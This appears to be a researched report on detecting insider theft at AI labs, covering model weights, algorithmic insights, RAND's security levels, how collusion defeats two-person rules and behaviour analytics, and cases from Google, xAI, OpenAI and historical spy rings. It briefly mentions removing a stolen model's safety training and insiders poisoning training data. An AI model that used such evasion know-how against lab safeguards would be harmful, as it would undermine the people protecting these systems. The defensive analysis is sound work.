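# Detecting insider theft at AI labs, including theft by several employees acting together

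## What can an insider take from an AI lab, and what does collusion change?

Insider theft is theft by someone the victim has given access to. At an AI lab, the thief may be a researcher, an engineer, a contractor or someone who recently left. They may take files or ideas. Staff need both for their work, so the lab cannot lock everyone out, but it can limit what each person can reach and watch for misuse of the access that remains. Many of these safeguards work well against a thief acting alone but much less well against two who help each other.

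### Model weights

The most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers an AI model learns from a very large body of data during training. Anyone who has these files can run the model, given enough computing power and the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together), which the files themselves may reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), starts from this point. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that a thief avoids. The lab also loses control over how the model is used. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a lab gave the model before release.

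RAND estimated that the weights of the leading models of 2024 took up terabytes (one terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected models to grow. A model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each fills two terabytes. Copying that much data takes time and is easier to notice, which helps the defender. But a thief may not need all of it. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the example to half a terabyte, and in some architectures a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advised security teams to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

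A lab keeps its weights in more than one place. Saved versions are in storage. The training cluster, a large group of linked chips, reads and rewrites the weights during training, and inference servers load them to answer users' requests. RAND distinguished five environments: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back.

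Employees in several roles work with these copies. Training engineers run the code that changes the weights, researchers fine-tune and study finished models, and operations staff load weights onto servers or set up a copy in a new data centre. Most of this work can be done without reading the full files, by sending inputs to the model and receiving outputs through a restricted interface. But popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives full access to the weights.

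The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have such access. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Under RAND's own benchmark for a lab that wants protection against insiders, 20 people can copy the weights, 50 can work directly with them on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code against them with a limit on the output.

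### Secrets that are not files

Algorithmic insights are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build and run, such as a new way of cleaning training data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this kind of secret in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They write that insights generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artefact. The same training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass an insight on. Participants in their workshop mentioned the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

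Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight is of little direct use to someone without chips, data and engineers, although they could still sell it. A rival that has all three can apply the insight to every model it trains afterwards.

The theft of weights is also easier to detect than the theft of insights, because moving a terabyte leaves traces in network and storage logs, while a conversation over dinner leaves none. Software can therefore do a lot against the theft of weights but little against the theft of an idea that an employee has memorised. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting insights is to divide knowledge so that few people hold a complete secret.

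### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, such as an employee, a contractor or a recent leaver. *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the threat slightly more broadly, as harm through authorised access or special understanding of an organisation. This also covers a former engineer whose account no longer works but who remembers how the systems fit together. In insider theft, the access is often legitimate, and the offence is exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the organisation's control.

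Insiders cause losses for different reasons. A malicious insider intends harm, for money, for a cause or out of resentment; CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* mentions staff who want to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal. A coerced insider acts under threat. RAND described recruiters who talk an employee into a small favour, such as copying one file, then threaten to report it unless the employee does more. A careless insider means no harm but leaves a password exposed or a server badly configured. RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to people without malice.

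These groups overlap in practice, because a recruiter can hide who they are and what they want. A recruiter might tell an employee who believes AI should advance more slowly a story tailored to that belief. The employee might then act deliberately but be wrong about whom they are helping.

An insider programme (the team, rules and tools an organisation uses to deal with insiders) also has to consider harms other than theft. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported that CISA's revised guide warns of privileged insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Such sabotage calls for partly different checks.

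### Where insiders stand on RAND's scale

To compare insiders with hackers and intelligence services, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
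| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means but significant access | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
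| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

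RAND's threat categories first include insiders at OC3, so SL3 is the lowest security level designed to stop them. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were around that level, just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

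An employee recruited by a state does not fit neatly into OC3. RAND counted human intelligence gathering among the skills of an OC4 operation, and a spy service that bribes an engineer combines the engineer's access with its own money and patience. RAND also defined the classes by budget, time, skill and prior access, not by the number of insiders. A lab at SL3 therefore has some reason to think it is safe from one disgruntled researcher, but it cannot tell from the scale whether it is safe from three working together.

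RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Five of the 38 fall under human intelligence:

- bribes and cooperation;
- extortion;
- candidate placement, in which an adversary trains people and helps them to get hired;
- organisational leverage, for example through an investor who pushes the company into a partnership that carries access with it;
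- access that the organisation's own leaders approve, often covertly.

Bribery, extortion and placement give the attacker an insider, while the other two methods target the company as a whole. Insiders can also use methods that RAND placed under other headings, such as walking up to a machine, using a credential that a colleague left exposed or finding a poorly guarded copy. For the theft of insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 vectors. The six new ones include former employees and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in what seems to be ordinary conversation.

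### Collusion and its forms

Collusion means two or more insiders knowingly cooperating in a theft, with or without an outside sponsor. Two colleagues may plan the theft together, or one employee may decide to steal and recruit a colleague who has access they lack. A competitor or an intelligence officer may also recruit several employees and direct each of them separately. Those employees may never meet, and if they don't, the company's records may contain little that connects them.

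A thief may also trick a colleague into helping, for example by giving a plausible reason for a request the colleague has to approve. This is not collusion, because the colleague does not knowingly take part, but the safeguard still fails. An investigator who looks only at the records may mistake the deceived colleague for an accomplice.

CISA uses the similar term "collusive threats" differently, for cases in which one or more insiders work with an external actor, frequently cybercriminals who recruit staff to enable fraud. The term covers a lone employee who sells files to a competitor, but not two employees who steal files to start their own company without an outsider's help. This distinction matters when reading American guidance, because an employee whose only accomplice is an outside buyer must still get past every internal safeguard alone.

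### Why safeguards weaken when people cooperate

Suppose a lab keeps a weight file on a server, and nothing can leave that server without approval. One engineer, Anna, can read the file but cannot send it anywhere. Another, Ben, can approve transfers but cannot read the file. Neither can steal it alone, but if they cooperate, Anna can request a transfer and Ben can approve it. The log would then show two people using the permissions their jobs gave them.

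The weakness is easy to express as a probability. Say that one engineer in a thousand would steal. If Anna's honesty and Ben's were independent of each other, both would be dishonest in one pair out of a million. The correct calculation, however, is

P(both steal) = P(Anna steals) × P(Ben joins, given that Anna steals).

If Anna can look for a partner, and Ben would agree one time in ten, the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the risk under independence. The figures are invented, but friendship, a shared grievance or a shared paymaster would also raise the second factor.

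Cooperation also carries a risk for the thieves, because anyone Anna approaches may refuse and report her. If a colleague agrees to help, though, there is one fewer person who might speak up about her behaviour. RAND cited a US Department of Defense report on convicted employees who had exfiltrated data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest.

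Collusion weakens some safeguards only gradually. RAND gave the example of a quota that lets each approved researcher take one gigabyte of output a month from a server that holds weights. One person would need 1,000 months to remove a terabyte, and two people would need 500. Even if they needed to take only a tenth as much data, two people would need more than four years. A volume limit weakens in proportion to the number of thieves, but a rule that relies on one colleague's approval fails completely once that colleague joins the theft.

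Labs can combine several safeguards, and collusion affects each differently. Behaviour analytics software learns a person's or team's normal activity from logs and scores departures from it. Two people who split a theft may each depart less from their usual pattern than one person acting alone would.

Compartmentalisation divides information and systems so that each person can access only what their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments strict enough that no single insider can obtain a complete set of a lab's insights, but two insiders in different compartments can combine what they know.

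Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must approve or perform a sensitive action. Quorum approval is the general form, in which any k of n authorised people must approve. Such a rule stops a lone thief, but it works only if at least one of the required people is honest. RAND accounted for this in its SL4 benchmark, under which even two people together cannot physically reach the weights without further approval.

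Vetting means checking a person's background, finances, contacts and conduct before and during sensitive work. It can lower the chance that any one employee will steal. A tie between two employees who each look unremarkable is harder to find, because it may show up only when somebody compares their files.

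## What have insiders taken from AI companies so far?

Three cases, at Google, xAI and OpenAI, give an idea of what insiders at AI companies try to take. Only the Google case has led to a conviction, and much of what the public knows about the other two comes from the accusers. None of the three is a proven theft of model weights.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he had access to confidential information about the hardware and software in the company's supercomputing data centres.

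Ding took descriptions of how Google's AI data centres work. The jury found that the stolen trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Published figures for how much he took differ, partly because they count different things. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, more than 1,000 files in the February 2025 indictment, and more than 2,000 pages at the trial. Even the largest of these amounts is far smaller than a leading model's weights, so a volume limit designed to protect weights would probably have let Ding's files through.

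He uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment. Prosecutors said in the original indictment of March 2024 that he avoided Google's checks on copying by moving the contents of files into another kind of document before uploading them. During the same period, a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either role. One Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

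Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's Google identification card several times, so that the entry records showed him at the office. Neither Mint nor NDTV Profit reported that the intern knew about the files. If the intern did not know, this was not collusion, but the favour still made Google's entry records false.

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload. Prosecutors set out the sequence in the March 2024 indictment. Google detected Ding uploading more files while he was in China, and he told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched his older network activity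 and found the 2022 and 2023 uploads, and camera footage revealed the use of his card. Google had held a record of the main theft all along, but nobody examined it until there were other reasons to suspect him. Less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets, and requires the prosecution to show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

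On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had shown the jury Ding's application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China match the international level of computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads had stopped.

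The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported US sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

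### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop and train its Grok models, in a federal court in California. The company claimed that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock and, in July 2025, copied confidential files on xAI's technology to a personal system shortly before he resigned. xAI said it discovered the copying a little over two weeks later, when it reviewed logs from its security software. It also said that when it met Li and his lawyer, Li admitted taking files.

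In early September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage during a case and is not a finding that he stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not described misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it. This difficulty is common when an employee leaves for a competitor, because a company may be able to tell from its logs that files left but can rarely tell whether the new employer asked for or used them.

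### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The OpenAI case concerns spoken conversations more than files. Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, joined the company as an engineer in July 2025. Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* reports that he could move around the San Francisco headquarters and use internal tools, but was not authorised to attend meetings in the executive conference room at the centre of the case.

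Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind the television in that room, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and strategy. In a court memorandum described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors added that government officials met the executives there around the same dates. A prosecutor told the court in November that investigators had later found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. A recorder can capture secrets that storage logs don't cover, such as a plan nobody has written down yet.

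OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, two days after its alleged installation. Those two days may not be the whole period of recording, since news reports of the hearing gave no dates for the 540 recordings. (KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, captioned a still from the security footage as showing him plant the device on 5 October, which does not fit a device that OpenAI already had in its hands.)

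The complaint tied Alfozan to the recorder in several ways. Security footage showed him near the room more than once. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife had asked how to build and hide such a device. Security staff found a second recorder in his bag, though investigators did not say whether it held any recordings.

OpenAI has given its own models much of the credit. "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from," the company wrote in a statement quoted in Zee News' *OpenAI finds hidden recording device in office, employee arrested after FBI referral*, adding that this work identified a specific employee. According to news accounts of the court filings, staff found a recorder and prosecutors linked it to Alfozan through footage and chatbot queries, but these accounts do not confirm what the models contributed. Adam Pilton, a security adviser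 quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thought that people had done the key investigative work and that the models may have played a supporting role. He had no inside knowledge of the investigation, so his view is a reason for caution but does not refute OpenAI's claim. For now, the case is poor evidence that AI models can identify an insider without other leads.

The most serious suspicion, and the least settled, is possible help to a foreign state. Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. They also say he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News'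 *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. These allegations do not show that anyone told him to steal or that he passed documents to anyone.

The complaint charges the engineer only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge concerns the act of recording, so prosecutors can win without proving why he did it. In an October filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they called his conduct criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

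The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before his one-way flight to Riyadh, and OpenAI dismissed him. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused him bail on 19 October as a flight risk. His lawyers replied that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a naturalisation interview booked for November. By mid-November prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a prosecutor said on 24 November that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may hold such material for his work.

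Tse ordered Alfozan's release that day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, citing his communications with Saudi officials, and a hearing on the request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

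### Why stolen weights might never become public

None of these cases involves a proven theft, by one or several employees, of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ding took designs for data centres. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but this covers only what the company had found by then. Elsewhere in the industry, prosecutors have charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

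How much comfort a lab can draw from the lack of a public case depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Two things have to happen: the company must detect the theft, and the company or a prosecutor must then disclose it. So

P(no public case, given a theft) = 1 − P(detected) × P(disclosed, given detected).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an insider has already stolen weights from a leading lab. If companies detect half of such thefts and one in five of those becomes public, a theft would stay hidden 90 percent of the time, so the lack of a public case should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. If companies detected 90 percent of thefts and disclosed 90 percent of those, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent. These figures are invented, but what is known about detection and disclosure suggests that the real rates are closer to the first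 example.

A successful theft may have happened without the victim knowing. Stealing weights leaves traces, but they help only if somebody looks at them, and Google's staff searched Ding's old activity more than a year after he began taking files. Some OpenAI employees have also warned about weaknesses in that company's security.

A company that detects a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Customers and investors would learn from a public case that its controls failed, and a trial can reveal details of the secret it wants to protect. The company may also be unable to prove what the employee took or where it went. Dismissing the employee and demanding the files back is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and outsiders may never hear of the theft.

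Prosecutors bring few cases, ten to twenty a year according to Lyons, who testified on corporate espionage in April 2026. That count reflects what prosecutors can prove more than how much theft occurs. It may also miss cases that look like espionage to the victim but are brought on other grounds. The complaint against Alfozan, for example, alleges only illegal recording. Some suspects are also beyond prosecutors' reach. Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before he could be charged.

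Thefts also take time to become public. Ding made his first upload in May 2022, and prosecutors first indicted him in March 2024, so his theft was absent from the public record for 22 months. If an insider began copying files from a lab in 2025, the public might still not know.

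## How have groups of insiders stolen secrets, and how were they caught?

No AI lab is publicly known to have lost its model weights to a group of employees, so the evidence about group thefts comes from weapons laboratories, armed forces and chip makers, and from surveys of ordinary workplace fraud. Some of these groups were rings, whose members knew they were stealing together. Others look like groups only in hindsight, because one sponsor ran several sources who had never heard of each other. Investigators who catch one member of a ring can learn the others' names from that person, which is not possible when the sponsor kept its sources apart.

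### Separate sources with one sponsor

At Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had at least three sources who didn't know about each other. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had been passing secrets since 1941 when he reached the laboratory in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered his help to Soviet officials while on leave in New York that October. A few weeks later, David Greenglass, an army machinist, agreed to help after his wife came to New Mexico with a request from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs and Hall both knew the physics of the plutonium bomb, so Soviet scientists could check one man's account against the other's. Greenglass added sketches of parts from the workshop.

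American codebreakers later read parts of the wartime Soviet telegrams, which by 1949 had led them to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950. The Soviets had also taken a shortcut by having one courier, Harry Gold, collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on the same trip in June 1945. Once the FBI found Gold, he led it to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg.

Hall had used different couriers, so nobody in that chain could name him. The intercepted telegrams implicated him too, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never charged him. The telegrams were hard to use in court. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, note that prosecutors tried Rosenberg without the most damaging evidence against him, because publishing it would have compromised sensitive methods. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and an American court sentenced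 Greenglass to 15. The United States executed Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in 1953. Hall died in 1999. Historians did not publicly identify a fourth source at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

US prosecutors described a similar arrangement at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who could look up users' private details. Both dealt with the same Saudi official, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, and prosecutors said both looked up accounts of interest to the Saudi government. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. He left Twitter in May 2015, the same month Alzabarah allegedly began a search that grew to more than 6,000 accounts, so the official still had a source inside the company. The public case relies more on the two men having the same paymaster than on any plan between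 them.

According to press reports, intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. The company confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2025 the US Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors had tried one of the charges in the wrong district.

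Several thefts at one company may not have a common handler. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, counted three major cases of theft for China at Apple's self-driving-car programme and blamed a system of state incentives. Lyons co-founded a group that campaigns against economic espionage and was asking for new laws. If he is right, three employees who respond to the same incentive may share no courier, contact or plan. Investigators looking for links between them might find only that they were colleagues.

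### Rings built by someone who had lost access

John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled the keys to the Navy's ciphers, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell them. He worked alone until the mid-1970s, when he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman. After Walker retired in 1976, Whitworth's access replaced his own. Walker later brought in his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on an aircraft carrier. Walker collected what the others took and dealt with the Soviets himself.

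The ring lasted until 1985, and people Walker had trusted reported it or offered to. His former wife, Barbara, had known for years. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reports that she had gone with him to dead drops, the hiding places where spies leave material for their handlers. She went to the FBI in November 1984. Walker had also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, then in the army, who refused and later spoke to the FBI as well. Whitworth had written anonymously to the FBI in 1984, offering to expose a spy ring, but he broke off the exchange before agents could identify him.

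John and Arthur Walker received life sentences and died in prison in 2014. Whitworth received 365 years and Michael Walker 25, of which he served about 15. The Department of Defense set up a commission under General Richard Stilwell to review its security practices. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) recounts that the department followed the commission's advice and founded PERSEREC, a research centre for personnel security, in 1986. PERSEREC produced both of these studies of American spies.

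Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant in West Germany, also turned to recruiting after he retired and lost access to classified papers. Herbig and Wiskoff count seven Americans in his ring. One of them, Kelly Warren, was a clerk with an infantry division. Like Whitworth, she had a modest rank but had the access that the organiser lacked. She let Conrad copy the division's plans for a counterattack if the Soviets invaded Europe. He sold the plans to Hungarian intelligence, which passed them to Moscow. Warren was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

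According to US prosecutors, UMC, a Taiwanese chip company, used secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in a project to develop memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. Stephen Chen, who ran a Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, left for UMC in 2015, and UMC then hired two of Micron's engineers. Prosecutors said one of the engineers took more than 900 Micron files with him. Micron took its suspicions to Taiwanese investigators, who searched UMC's offices in February 2017.

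The legal results were mixed. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, against losses that Micron put as high as $8.75 billion, according to Lyons. A Taiwanese court convicted the engineers that year, and appeal judges reduced the penalties in 2022. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024, which Lyons did not mention when he told the Senate that employees had passed the technology to the company. The case is good evidence of how a former manager can draw in former colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese partner knew the technology was stolen.

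In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors brought a similar case over the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. They indicted Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment maker, and two engineers who still worked at TSMC at the time of the alleged theft. Chen had allegedly asked former colleagues for confidential files to help his new employer win orders for its etching machines. Prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, arguing that it had failed to prevent the theft.

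TSMC's monitoring detected unusual access to files, and the company dismissed staff and reported the matter. Its logs could cover only people who still had accounts. An organiser who has left no longer appears in the old employer's records, except perhaps as someone current staff call or message, and people often contact former colleagues for innocent reasons.

### A family with several employers

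In February 2026 a US grand jury indicted two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, on charges of stealing secrets from Google and other technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reported 14 felony counts and said the Google secrets concerned Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. All three are Iranian nationals. Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google and Soroor was an intern there, and both later joined another company. Khosravi had applied to Google several times without success and worked elsewhere.

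Each member therefore had access that the others lacked. Prosecutors say that Samaneh moved hundreds of Google files to a messaging platform, into channels named after each of the three, and that Soroor added more. Copies later turned up on personal devices and on the work devices Khosravi and Soroor had from their other employers. In its account, the US Department of Justice does not identify a recruiter or say that Iran directed them. The charges are for stealing trade secrets and obstructing justice, not for economic espionage.

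Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed an affidavit saying she had not shared confidential information outside Google. According to the indictment, she and her husband kept opening the Google files they already had, and over several months they photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from Google and Khosravi's employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer. Someone opened those photographs in Iran on a device associated with her.

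If the allegations are true, Google detected one member of the group, but the group kept operating for at least four more months. Google could not see what was on Khosravi's work laptop, and his employer had no obvious reason to know that his wife had just lost her access at Google. The arrests came two and a half years after the first detection. The three defendants are presumed innocent, and no court had tested the charges when prosecutors announced them.

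### How often American spies had accomplices

Learning how common groups are requires a count of many cases, not just individual examples. For espionage, the fullest published count is Herbig and Wiskoff's database of 150 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001. It includes people who were convicted and others against whom there was clear evidence, such as those who defected or died before trial. Herbig and Wiskoff used public sources and compared people who acted alone with those who acted in pairs or larger groups.

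| | Alone | In a pair | In a group of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 (57%) | 39 (26%) | 25 (17%) |
| Caught before passing any information | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Recruited, not self-appointed | 26% | 44% | 60% |
| Spied for five years or more, among those who passed information | 27% | 22% | 45% |

By this count, 43 percent of the spies had a partner. The share of spying operations with more than one participant is smaller, because a ring of seven is counted seven times in the table. The 39 people in pairs belonged to 27 pairs, since in 15 of the pairs the partner was a foreigner or escaped indictment and so is not in the database. The 25 people in groups belonged to eight groups. Adding the 86 spies who acted alone gives 121 operations, 71 percent of which had one participant.

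Collusion between insiders was rarer still. In several pairs, only one partner had any access to secrets. Ruby Schuler, for example, was a secretary at a defence contractor in Silicon Valley. From 1979 she let her lover, James Harper, into her boss's office on evenings and weekends to photocopy documents from the safe, and Harper sold them to Polish intelligence for at least $250,000. He had no clearance and did not work there. Because Schuler was the only insider, a rule requiring a second employee to open the safe could have stopped them.

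The last row of the table shows that, among spies who passed information, those in groups were more likely than lone spies to last five years. This is surprising, because each extra member is one more person who can talk, make a mistake or fall out with the others. If every spy had a 10 percent chance each year of exposing the operation, a lone spy would have a 59 percent chance of lasting five years, and a ring of four only about 12 percent.

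This could be true even if groups are no safer for thieves. The sample is small, because nine people account for the 45 percent and 11 of the 25 group members came from the Walker and Conrad rings. Cause may also run the other way, since a spy who survives for years has more time to recruit. And many lone spies failed because they were volunteers who had to find a buyer, and the buyer was often an FBI agent. That risk has little to do with working alone. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop who needed money, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he took for a Soviet officer. Taylor and Snow found many cases that ended this way among their own 139. In Herbig and Wiskoff's database, by contrast, all but one of the spies recruited by a foreign service passed something on.

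How people are recruited into a group also matters for detection. Foreign intelligence services recruited 20 of the 22 lone spies who did not volunteer. In groups of three or more, friends or relatives brought in ten of the 15 recruits. Herbig's later study, which covers 209 Americans up to 2015, suggests that recruitment by friends and family became more common. They brought in 21 percent of all recruits who began spying before 1980, 44 percent in the 1980s and 41 percent from 1990 onwards. These recruits knew their recruiter before any theft began, so their tie may predate the crime by years and have an innocent origin.

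Herbig also found that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent in the earliest period to 18 percent in the latest. The drop may reflect better counterintelligence. It may also reflect the study's timing, because someone who began in 2010 and was still undiscovered in 2015 could not be included.

One source on thefts from companies is a collection of insider cases kept by CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers fraud, sabotage, misuse and the theft of intellectual property. Carnegie Mellon's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) limits its statistics to US incidents with public information, most of them from federal criminal courts, and excludes cases that ended in dismissal or an out-of-court settlement. This is a serious gap for a technology company, because many trade-secret disputes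 are civil suits, such as xAI's claim against Xuechen Li, and those that settle are left out. Any rate of collusion drawn from the collection therefore describes insiders whom prosecutors pursued.

### What fraud cases add

Data on fraud cover far more cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about employees who enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. One person acted alone in 51 percent of the cases, two people acted together in 18 percent, and three or more did so in 31 percent.

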